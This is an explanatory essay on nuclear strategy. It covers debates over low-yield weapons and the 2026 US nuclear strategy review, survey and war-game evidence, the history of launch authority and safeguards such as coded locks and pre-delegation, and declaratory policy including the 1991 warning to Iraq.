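Both arguments could be right, because supporters are mainly talking about the enemy's threshold for using nuclear weapons and opponents about the owner's. A low-yield weapon deters because the enemy thinks its owner might use it. If the owner would use it only in retaliation, that willingness does not weaken the firebreak. But the owner could also use the same weapon first, and how far a promise not to do so can be trusted depends on the government that makes it.

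### Would Russia expect no reply?

The American case for new low-yield weapons has relied heavily on the theory that Russia would use one or a few nuclear weapons in a regional war to frighten NATO into ending it on Russian terms. This is called "escalate to de-escalate". The phrase is American, but the theory has some basis in Russian planning. In a 1999 exercise, Russian bombers simulated nuclear strikes after conventional forces had failed to stop a NATO attack. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported on leaked Russian military papers from 2008 to 2014 that discussed using tactical nuclear weapons if conventional losses became too heavy.

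These plans are meant to avoid defeat. Supporters of low-yield weapons also worry about a bolder plan, in which Russia seizes a Baltic state and then uses or threatens to use a nuclear weapon to keep it. There is less evidence for that plan. A Russian plan for limited use also does not show that the yield of American warheads affects Moscow's calculations, because Russian leaders might doubt that an American president would risk nuclear war over Estonia with weapons of any size.

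American officials have disagreed about how to respond to a low-yield nuclear attack. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes a war game from the Obama administration in which Russia, losing to NATO in the Baltic region, fired a low-yield nuclear weapon. A group of deputies chose to respond with conventional forces. Their superiors, playing the same scenario, chose a nuclear strike on Belarus, which had taken no part in the fighting. So Russia could not have counted on escaping a nuclear response, even before the United States built its newest low-yield warhead. But supporters of such warheads fear that an enemy would expect a conventional response like the one the deputies chose.

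### Can a nuclear war stay limited?

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there is no direct evidence about whether one would stay limited. Brodie wrote in 1955 that unrestricted war with tactical weapons leads to the same "utterly nihilistic result" as unrestricted strategic war. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, quote him and two historians of strategy who judged that exercises with simulated tactical weapons undermined claims that such a war could be kept limited. Neither statement rules out a war that stops after one or two explosions.

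Supporters rarely promise that a limited nuclear war would stay limited. Their argument requires only a reasonable chance that it would, and an enemy that prefers a limited loss to a general war. Opponents reply that leaders would be risking entire countries on that chance. The two sides disagree partly about probabilities that nobody can measure, and partly about whether preparing for limited nuclear war would make leaders overconfident.

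How a low-yield weapon is delivered also matters. In 2018 the political scientist Vipin Narang argued against putting low-yield warheads on submarine missiles because Russia could not tell whether an approaching missile carried one small warhead or several large ones. Defenders answered that one or two missiles could not disarm Russia, so it would not need to respond before they landed. This answer is convincing if Russia's warning system is working and its leaders are calm, but less so if earlier strikes have damaged the system or the leaders think the missile is aimed at them personally.

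### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb provided an early test, in the 1970s, of the claim that smaller effects weaken public revulsion. Samuel Cohen, the RAND physicist who proposed imaginary nuclear weapons to the State Department, had conceived it in 1958. It is a small hydrogen bomb that releases an unusually large share of its energy as neutrons, which pass through tank armour and kill the crew, while the smaller blast leaves more of the surrounding towns standing. The US Army wanted neutron warheads for missiles and artillery shells in West Germany, where Soviet tanks would have to pass close to German villages.

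The *Washington Post* revealed the neutron bomb programme in June 1977, and Europeans were outraged. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called the bomb a perversion of thinking, and Soviet propaganda presented it as the ideal capitalist weapon because it killed people and spared property. President Jimmy Carter postponed producing it in April 1978. Ronald Reagan ordered production three years later, but the United States kept the weapons at home and retired them in the early 1990s.

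Here a weapon designed to do less damage caused more revulsion than the larger ones already in Germany. That counts against the simple claim that people mind nuclear weapons less when they are smaller. But many protesters objected because the bomb seemed more usable, which was also the opponents' main fear. The public also objected only after a newspaper reported on the bomb.

### From a research ban to the W76-2

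In 1991, as the Cold War ended, two analysts from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory proposed new nuclear weapons of 10 tons, 100 tons and 1 kiloton for wars against regional dictators. Congress responded in 1993 by banning research and development that could lead to producing a new nuclear weapon below 5 kilotons. The ban did not affect weapons the United States already had, such as the B61 bomb, which has low-yield settings.

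George W. Bush's administration wanted the ban lifted. As Reddie and Goldblum note, its 2002 review of nuclear policy named three kinds of targets for specialised weapons: buried facilities, chemical and biological agents, and moving targets. This argument was about what a weapon could destroy and had little to do with raising an enemy's threshold for nuclear use. Congress repealed the ban in 2003 but required its own approval before engineers could develop such a weapon, and over the next two years it refused to fund the main projects.

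The first Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018 proposed a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles and a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* quotes the review's claim that more low-yield options would "raise the nuclear threshold" by denying enemies any advantage in limited escalation. Amato (2026) still defends this reasoning in *Not Imaginary* and argues that the gap in American deterrence is real.

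The submarine warhead, the W76-2, is a modified version of a warhead of about 100 kilotons and first went on patrol at the end of 2019. The United States already had B61 bombs, but supporters wanted the W76-2 because a submarine missile can arrive in well under an hour without any ally's permission, while an aircraft has to get through air defences to drop a bomb.

Joe Biden called the W76-2 warhead a bad idea as a candidate, but his administration kept it. His administration did try to cancel the cruise missile, but Congress funded it anyway. The navy now plans to field the missile by 2032, according to *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026). The W76-2 was at sea when Russia considered using nuclear weapons in Ukraine in 2022, but there is no good evidence that it influenced the decision. American warnings at the time seem to have pointed to a conventional response,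 which suggests that a response to a small nuclear strike can be credible without being nuclear.

### The 2026 nuclear strategy review

On 3 March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told a Senate committee there would be no formal posture review. Two weeks later Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary of defence, told a House subcommittee that the department was conducting a smaller "nuclear strategy review". Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, reports that the review would cover the number of strategic weapons needed against Russia and China together, and additional regional options. Kadlec said work on those options would use existing warheads and platforms. He also wrote that the arsenal's purpose was to keep China from using nuclear weapons first, not to win a nuclear war.

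Colby described the purpose more fully at a conference in Omaha on 5 August. He wanted "rationally employable, limited options" that had some chance of managing escalation. He said a strategy could not depend on blowing up the world, and that political leaders would probably refuse to carry out a threat that would do far more harm than the stakes justified. American governments have traditionally declined to admit that the United States and China are vulnerable to each other, but Colby came close, saying that neither could "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons.

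NBC News had published its own account that day, which Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/6/26* (2026) excerpts. Five people familiar with the classified plans said the strategy emphasised the possible use of shorter-range tactical weapons in a regional war with China or Russia. NBC also reported that the review would give less weight to "damage limitation", the ability to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before it can launch them. Publicly, Colby said only that he had no policy change to announce and that the review would not be published, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026).

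Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces and is leading the review with Colby, told reporters that a greater variety of launchers would raise the threshold for any enemy considering nuclear use in a region. He said it would also create "ambiguity" about which weapons were there, which he considers an advantage because it complicates an enemy's plans. Opponents of low-yield weapons consider this ambiguity one of the main dangers, since an enemy that cannot tell which weapons it faces may assume the worst.

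The officials did not make clear whether the new options are meant for answering a nuclear attack or for starting nuclear use. They said declared policy, which already allows first use in extreme circumstances, would stay the same. Colby's earlier writing is more explicit. In 2014 he predicted that Washington might rely on nuclear weapons to compensate for conventional inferiority in a war over Taiwan. Liang reports that in 2022 Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and arms factories. The case for raising an enemy's threshold doesn't support such strikes, because they would require a lower American threshold, much like NATO's in 1954.

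Critics attacked the review from opposite directions. Madelyn Creedon, Eric Edelman and three other former officials and advisers had warned in May against assuming that Russian and Chinese leaders reason like Americans. *Trump's nuclear review* (Creedon, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterrence depends on threatening what those leaders value most, including their regimes, security services and nuclear forces. The five want more deployed strategic warheads and stronger regional forces. One of them, Narang, had opposed the W76-2.

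Some Republicans in Congress object to giving up nuclear superiority. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), they argue that an enemy will accept a small American strike without replying only if it knows it would lose a larger exchange. This is a serious problem for Colby, because if neither side can win a larger exchange, fear has to keep both from escalating, yet he assumes the same fear is too weak to prevent a small first strike. He could answer that the fear is greatest after the first explosion, but the pressure to reply is also greatest then.

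Arms control advocates welcomed the reported move away from damage limitation, because the threat of a disarming strike gives Russia and China a reason to launch early. But the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) opposes building more tactical weapons. It notes that the United States already has the B61-12 bomb and the W76-2, and argues that building more without rejecting first use signals an intention to fight with them. *Тактика вместо стратегии* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, compares Colby's approach to "escalate to de-escalate", the strategy that Americans had attributed to Russia.

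On 30 September, *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) made public Colby's testimony for a closed Senate briefing held that month. Colby wrote that the Pentagon was increasing the president's options for "deterring or responding effectively to a nuclear contingency". That wording suggests retaliation, though it leaves room for other uses. Officials had announced no results by early December 2026. The law requires the executive branch to give Congress a summary of any new guidance on nuclear use 60 days before it takes effect, so legislators may learn some details that the public does not.

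### A survey in India and Pakistan

Most surveys about nuclear use don't distinguish small weapons from large ones. In early 2023, political scientists surveyed 4,155 Indians by phone and 2,000 Pakistanis at home, and the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the results in April 2026. Respondents heard about a fight over Kashmir in which the rival country struck a military base in a rural part of their own country. The strike was randomly described as either conventional or low-yield nuclear, with the same number of deaths in both versions.

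Some respondents then chose between a conventional strike and a low-yield nuclear strike that would kill the same number of people. About 59 percent of Indians and 61 percent of Pakistanis chose the nuclear strike. Most Americans asked about the laboratory in Syria preferred conventional missiles when nuclear ones would work equally well. The scenarios differ too much for a precise comparison, but the Indian and Pakistani respondents do not seem to have seen using a nuclear weapon as a drawback.

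Others could also choose a high-yield strike that would kill several times as many people. Pakistanis' choices then depended heavily on whether India's strike had been conventional or nuclear. After a conventional strike, about 51 percent chose a conventional reply, 38 percent a low-yield nuclear one and 12 percent a high-yield one. After a nuclear strike, the shares were 24, 45 and 31 percent. In India, about 40 percent chose the low-yield reply and around 30 percent the high-yield one, whether Pakistan's strike had been conventional or nuclear. Most Indians were therefore willing to use nuclear weapons first, even though Pakistan could retaliate.

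The Pakistani result calls for some caution. The main analysis includes only people who correctly remembered which kind of strike the story described, and Pakistanis were much more likely to remember a nuclear strike correctly than a conventional one. The nuclear and conventional groups left in the analysis may therefore have differed in more than the story they heard. The researchers found broadly similar results when they included everyone.

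A third group read the same three options with descriptions of what each weapon does, including the fireball and radiation. Among Indians who had heard about a conventional strike, the descriptions lowered support for a high-yield reply by about 5 percentage points and raised support for a conventional one by about the same amount. They made no clear difference among Pakistanis overall. In both countries, people who felt far more warmly towards their compatriots than towards the rival's citizens were 10 or 11 points more likely to choose the high-yield strike, but only when they had not read the descriptions. The descriptions did not reduce their support for low-yield weapons.

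Many respondents who chose the smaller weapon said they wanted to spare civilians. One wanted the other side's people to suffer less and its army to suffer more. This supports the opponents' claim that moral concern can lead people to favour a small nuclear weapon when they compare it with a large one. But every respondent had a low-yield option, so the survey cannot show how many would have chosen conventional weapons if the only nuclear choice had been a large one.

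### An online war game

Reddie and Goldblum varied whether low-yield nuclear weapons were available in SIGNAL, an online game they built. Three players run imaginary countries, two of which have nuclear weapons. Over five rounds, players score points by building cities and bases, gathering resources and keeping their territory. In each round, they first place tokens and face-down cards to signal or bluff about what they may do, then choose which cards to play.

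In 209 games, those two countries had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six hexagons. In another 216 games, they also had a precise low-yield weapon that destroyed one hexagon and a nuclear weapon that disabled infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people, using similar arsenals. Respondents advised a leader through a dispute over a foreign base, a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat. The percentages below are calculated from their published regression results.

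| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Small weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| Game: somebody used a nuclear weapon | 73% | 73% |
| Game, leaving out the final round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey: respondent recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey: respondent recommended high-yield use | 33% | 20% |
| Survey: nuclear use was the top recommendation | 9% | 15% |

The game showed no effect of low-yield weapons on nuclear use, but with 425 games, a real difference of about 8 percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected. In one analysis, Reddie and Goldblum excluded the final round because players knew nobody could retaliate after it. The difference in nuclear use between games with and without low-yield weapons grew to 5 points, which could still be chance. Players also used high-yield weapons slightly less often when they had low-yield ones, but that difference was too small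 to be reliable.

In the survey, offering respondents low-yield weapons nearly doubled the share who recommended nuclear use, while fewer recommended high-yield weapons. Part of the increase may come from the survey's format, because respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked and those offered low-yield weapons had more nuclear options. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

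The game is more demanding than the survey, since opponents react and players lose territory. But players used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of games even when they had only high-yield ones. Real governments have never used nuclear weapons so readily, and players have no real victims to pity. Because players were already so willing to use high-yield weapons, the results are weak evidence of whether low-yield ones would erode a taboo.

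Neither experiment tests the supporters' central claim, which concerns a war in which one side has small nuclear weapons and the other has only large ones. In SIGNAL both nuclear countries had the same arsenal, and the Indian and Pakistani respondents always had a small weapon with which to reply. To test whether small weapons deter, researchers would have to compare simulated wars in which both sides have them with wars in which only one does, and see whether that side uses them more often when its opponent has none. Even that would not show how a real government would react to a nuclear explosion on its own troops.

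## Who can order nuclear use, and what prevents unauthorised use?

The belief that first use is wrong applies mainly to leaders, and it can keep a war conventional only if they decide whether to use nuclear weapons. An officer who can fire one without authorisation may not share the belief, or may think that a nuclear war has already started. Low-yield weapons make this risk harder to manage because armies want them near the front, where troops may lose contact with the capital.

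### Always and never

A government needs its nuclear weapons to work whenever the leader orders their use, because an enemy might otherwise hope to escape retaliation. It also needs them never to work without such an order. Most safeguards that meet this second need put an obstacle between the weapon and its user, and that obstacle could also block a legitimate order.

| Safeguard | Whom it stops | How it could block a legitimate order |
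|---|---|---|
| Civilians hold the weapons | Officers acting on their own | The weapons reach the forces too late |
| Only the leader may order use | Everyone else | An enemy kills the leader or cuts communications |
| Coded lock | A thief, an ally or a disobedient crew | The code is lost or never arrives |
| Two people must act together | One disturbed person | One of the two is dead or unwilling |

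American commanders try to measure how well they meet the first demand. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes an official estimate of the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. Officials do not combine this estimate with their estimate of the weapons' reliability, so the overall chance that an order would succeed is unknown.

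General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Bill Clinton, wrote in a memoir that Clinton's authorisation codes were missing for months, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010). Shelton wrote that a retaliatory strike would have been impossible without them. If he was right, codes meant to stop impostors from ordering a nuclear strike would also have stopped the president from ordering one.

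### Truman and the generals

Truman approved the Hiroshima attack informally and signed no order for it. He took control only on 10 August 1945, when he halted the atomic bombing and the army's chief of staff told the head of the bomb project not to release another bomb on Japan "without express authority from the President". A 1946 law then made his control practical by giving the weapons to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so the armed forces no longer held them.

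In May 1948 no rule specified who could order an atomic attack. The army secretary, Kenneth Royall, asked for one that month and suggested that the Joint Chiefs might have the authority. On 21 July the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman to give the armed forces custody of the whole stockpile. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that soldiers needed to handle a weapon before they could rely on it.

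The historian Wellerstein (2025) retells the meeting from the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. The air force secretary compared the bomb to a product that a manufacturer improves after customers complain. Truman answered that they had to treat the bomb differently from rifles and cannon. Royall then complained that 98 percent of the money for atomic energy had gone into weapons, and said this made no sense if the country wasn't going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

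In September 1948 a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". Wellerstein identifies it as the first official document to establish the president's sole authority. No law established that authority. The White House was mistaken when it declared during the Korean War that "by law" only the president could authorise atomic attack, because the 1946 Atomic Energy Act covered only the transfer of weapons.

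Wellerstein argues that Truman's control over the bomb helped to establish the norm of non-use, according to a review by the Society for U.S. Intellectual History. This is plausible, since any proposal to use the bomb needed the approval of a president who disliked it. But sole authority gives the same power to a successor who thinks of the bomb as ordinary ammunition.

### Eisenhower's advance authority

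Under Eisenhower, most American nuclear weapons moved from civilian to military custody. Truman had let the air force have nine complete bombs, but when Eisenhower left office in January 1961 the armed forces held about 90 percent of more than 18,000 weapons. New bombs came sealed and ready to use, and officials feared that a surprise attack would leave no time to hand weapons over to the military.

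The same fear led Eisenhower to approve pre-delegation, which means authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. He signed general guidelines in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959. The instructions, which Burr (2001) published with some passages still secret, covered the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others. These commanders could act if an enemy attacked the United States or a major American force abroad and they could not reach the president in time. Their authority lasted only until they could reach him or his successor.

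In some cases, the instructions allowed nuclear use even if the enemy had not used nuclear weapons first. If Soviet-led troops had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started nuclear war on his own judgement. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it matched NATO's plans at the time to use nuclear weapons early.

He tried to limit the danger by tightening the wording himself. He said giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven senior officers to read the instructions. Dulles worried that the allies would find out and restrict nuclear use from their territory, or even expel American forces.

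Kennedy and Johnson seem to have kept these arrangements. In October 1968 Johnson approved a change that required a conventional response to a conventional attack, which brought the instructions more in line with the firebreak. When the first documents became public in 1998, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of pre-delegation still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*), but what remains of it today is secret.

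### Kennedy's locks

Kennedy worried more about weapons in Europe, where allied forces trained to use American warheads. Members of Congress who toured bases there in 1960 had seen allied aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. In documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, officials discuss the risk of an ally seizing a weapon or of "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

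Their solution was the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock that keeps a weapon from being armed without a code held by higher authority. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, offered him five programmes. The cheapest, at about $3 million, covered only the quick-reaction weapons that most worried officials. Kennedy chose the most expensive, at about $23 million, which covered weapons for both American and allied forces in NATO. He gave the order on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which includes Wiesner's analysis. Wiesner expected installation to finish in August 1964.

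Wiesner thought the locks would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter troops from using weapons without permission during a battle. They could not fully protect a weapon that an organised group had captured. He also noted that officials could keep the code at any level of command, down to the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held the code, control would be much the same as before the lock was fitted.

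Wiesner could not offer a lock for the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon, because of its size and because troops might take it close to the front. It therefore had no lock where soldiers might be most tempted to use it. The army had withdrawn it by the early 1970s. Until 1997, American missile submarines could fire without a code from outside. The navy had argued that a submarine might lose contact with headquarters and that a launch required many people on board to cooperate.

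### Eight zeros

The locks on Minuteman missiles, which the United States keeps in underground silos, supposedly had the code 00000000. The story comes from Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later became a nuclear security researcher. After it spread, the air force told Congress that crews had never used eight zeros "to enable or launch" a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) answered by citing the air force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, crews were to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering another number. A step for entering a code first appeared in 1978, after the air force had replaced the panels. The air force made the change to let one of the two officers sleep on duty, according to its official history for 1977. To make that safe, it removed the enabling code from the launch centre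 and arranged for headquarters to send the code with a launch order.

Blair's documents are convincing on the main point, that before 1977 the crews already had everything they needed to enable the missiles. The denial doesn't explain why the air force had to take the code out of the launch centres. But the eight zeros could not launch a missile by themselves, because officers also had to turn keys together. The title of Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos* also exaggerates how long the zeros were in use, since the Pentagon was still postponing a decision on Minuteman locks in August 1963.

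### Moscow and London

Soviet leaders distrusted their own officers. A special directorate of the defence ministry looked after the warheads, and the General Staff, the central military command, came to hold the codes for launching long-range missiles. The Russian president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase linked to this system. Outsiders don't know whether the president needs either of the others to agree.

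A surprise attack could kill all three. Perimeter, a system that the Soviet Union put into service in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation even then. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the General Staff had failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch special rockets. These rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

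In Yarynich's account, Perimeter's crew still had to act before it could fire, although its Western nickname, the "Dead Hand", suggests a machine that fires by itself. He thought it made nuclear war less likely, because a leader who trusted it could ignore a doubtful warning and wait. The risk is that a few officers, cut off from everyone else, would have to decide whether the sensors were right. In 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces said the system still existed.

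Britain relies more on the discipline of its officers. Until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key much like one for a bicycle lock. Only the prime minister may order nuclear use, but the crew of a British missile submarine can fire without a code from London, provided several of them act together. Each new prime minister also writes a letter by hand to the commander of each submarine, who opens it only if an attack appears to have destroyed the British government. The letter may tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate or to use his own judgement.

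### Tactical weapons in Cuba, 1962

The Cuban missile crisis tested Soviet control over weapons thousands of miles from Moscow. American intelligence found the missiles that could reach American cities but did not know that Soviet forces also had tactical warheads on the island. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 of them: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and 6 bombs. McNamara was shocked to learn about them at a conference in Havana in 1992.

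As far as the Archive's researchers know, Soviet officers in Cuba could not fire the long-range missiles without codes from Moscow, but they could fire the tactical weapons. In early September the defence ministry drafted an order allowing the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, to use the tactical weapons against an American attack if he could not contact Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. But General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that commanders had received the same permission orally.

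On the night of 22 October 1962, the Soviet leadership considered using tactical nuclear weapons. Notes of the meeting, in the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union's *Protocol No. 60* (1962), list using the tactical weapons but not yet the strategic ones as one possibility, then record an instruction that no forces should use atomic weapons at first. Five days later, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK*, Malinovsky (1962) "categorically" confirmed to Pliyev the ban on using any nuclear weapon without orders from Moscow.

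The Archive concludes that Soviet troops would very likely have used tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing. Other historians think Pliyev never had the authority to use them during the crisis. The telegram fits both views. The word "confirm" implies that a ban already existed, but Moscow had less reason to repeat the ban if everyone on the island understood it. Either way, Moscow was relying on obedience alone, which an American invasion would have severely strained.

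Moscow also considered transferring the weapons to Cuba. In early November Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy in Havana, proposed training Cubans to take over all the remaining Soviet arms. Then Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to fire on American aircraft and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba possessed tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan decided that the Soviet Union could not control Cuba. He told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law prohibited the transfer, an explanation he had suggested to Moscow that day. The warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

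### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. In the popular story, three officers on the submarine B-59 had to agree before it could fire its nuclear torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, and one other officer were in favour, but Vasili Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You and almost everyone you know owe your life to this man* (2016) repeats this story but warns that the details are controversial.

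The known testimony is more complicated. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on board, does not mention a vote in his account, which Mozgovoi (2002) published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. Orlov recalled that Savitsky lost his temper while American ships were dropping explosive signals around the submerged boat. Savitsky shouted that they would "blast them now", then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

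According to later witnesses, the greater danger came after B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October. An American plane flew low over it with a searchlight, firing its guns nearby. Savitsky thought he was under attack, called for an emergency dive and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the way down from the bridge. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called the captain back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Peace News, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, reports that the crew of an American destroyer was apologising for the plane's behaviour.

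None of the men who gave this version saw what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov on the bridge. Arkhipov was there, but he was angry that the story had come out. His 1997 speech, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, describes temperatures of 50 degrees Celsius or more, fainting sailors and the blinding searchlight. It suggests that a captain might have dived by instinct and then taken the gunfire for an act of war, but it doesn't describe Arkhipov's own part or discuss using the nuclear torpedo.

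There is fairly good evidence that Savitsky ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, but poor evidence that Arkhipov cast a deciding vote. A taboo could have done little to restrain Savitsky in those minutes, because he believed the war had already begun.

### A valid order from the president

Custody rules, locks and two-person rules are meant to stop people who lack authority. None of them stops an American president who deliberately orders a nuclear strike. The defence secretary has no veto, and the president does not need Congress's approval. Officers must refuse a clearly illegal order, but lawyers disagree about when nuclear use is illegal, and a missile crew can check only that an order is genuine. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training for Minuteman duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force discharged him. In its view, crews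 who stop to judge each order would weaken deterrence.

The war with Iran revived the debate over sole authority. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue that President Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to an unwise nuclear strike. Their diagnosis is hard to test from a distance, but any system that depends on one person's judgement runs a similar risk. Calls for limits continued after Trump ruled out nuclear use in April. On 1 November, Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* that more than 200 organisations were asking Congress to prevent a nuclear attack.

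The main proposal is the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised their first use. The president could still retaliate alone. Resistbot's petition for the Act, *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, notes that the bill has no Republican cosponsors in either chamber.

Defenders of sole authority argue that a missile from a submarine could arrive in about fifteen minutes, too soon for a president to consult many people. This is a good argument for sole authority over retaliation, but a president planning to strike first usually has days or weeks to decide. Their better arguments about first use are that requiring a public vote would warn the enemy, and that allies who rely on an American threat of first use might stop believing it. Requiring the defence secretary or another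 senior official to agree would avoid the public vote, but presidents choose those officials and can dismiss them.

### Human control and AI

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress wrote a similar principle into American law the next month, requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. But these commitments still allow AI in the work that comes before a decision.

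Daryl Kimball raised this problem in July 2026 at a meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy. In his speech, which the Arms Control Association published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he quoted the head of American nuclear forces, who had said in March that AI was "now integral" to how the command interprets large amounts of data. Kimball warned that faster operations could leave people too little time to oversee both the decisions and the plans behind them. A president could make the final choice in person and still depend on AI to interpret what was happening.

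Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983 when computers showed five American missiles on their way. Petrov could not launch anything, but his superiors would have relied on his report, and he told them it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new and that ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

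## What do governments say about when they would use nuclear weapons?

Most nuclear-armed governments announce when they might use nuclear weapons and when they would not. Strategists call these statements declaratory policy. Nothing forces a leader to follow them in a crisis, but enemies, allies and a government's own military planners take them into account.

A government that promises no first use says it will use nuclear weapons only after an enemy has used them, which puts the limit at the firebreak. A negative security assurance is a narrower promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, or threaten them with such an attack, usually on condition that they belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many governments also practise deliberate ambiguity by not specifying which attacks would bring a nuclear response, so an enemy has to allow for one even if it uses only chemical,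 biological or conventional weapons.

### The warning to Iraq

In January 1991 an American-led coalition was about to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and American commanders expected it to use them again. In a letter that the White House (1991) later published, President George H. W. Bush warned the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, not to use chemical or biological weapons or destroy Kuwait's oil fields, and said he would hold Saddam responsible for terrorist attacks. Bush wrote that Saddam and his country would "pay a terrible price" if Saddam ordered such acts, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

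James Baker, the secretary of state, took the letter to Geneva on 9 January, but the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, refused to deliver it. Baker told Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, Americans would demand vengeance, and "we have the means to exact it". He also warned that the coalition would then aim to remove the Iraqi government.

Bush had already ruled out a nuclear reply to a chemical attack at a Camp David meeting on 24 December. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan 2000) compares what the participants wrote afterwards. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, recalled avoiding even unspoken nuclear threats, because it is bad practice to threaten something you don't intend to do. Baker recalled deliberately leaving Aziz with the impression that chemical attacks could bring tactical nuclear retaliation, which was a bluff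 given Bush's decision.

Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons against the coalition. Wafic al-Samarrai, the former head of Iraqi military intelligence, later said that Saddam had held back because he feared American nuclear retaliation. Sagan gives three reasons to doubt this. Posing as the victim of nuclear threats could win Saddam sympathy abroad. At home, it sounded better to say that he had held back to spare the Iraqi people a nuclear attack than that he had feared for his own position. And Iraq ordered terrorist attacks and set fire to the Kuwaiti oil fields, two of the three things Bush had said he would not tolerate.

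Iraqi records that American forces captured after 2003 show that Saddam Hussein feared an American nuclear strike, but not that this fear kept him from using chemical weapons. The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* describes mass evacuation drills in Baghdad. It also quotes Saddam as agreeing to put chemical warheads on missiles only in case of "great necessity". The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, so he may never have thought the necessity was great enough. Readings of the captured records differ on how well deterrence worked. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, concludes that American and Israeli threats played only a minimal part in protecting Israel from chemical weapons. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* concludes that deterrence succeeded, but because of several factors rather than one policy.

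### American policy since 1995

In April 1995 the United States renewed its assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons against members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did not have them. The only exception was if such a state joined a nuclear power in attacking the United States, its forces or its allies. Read literally, this ruled out a nuclear reply to a chemical attack by Iraq or Libya acting alone.

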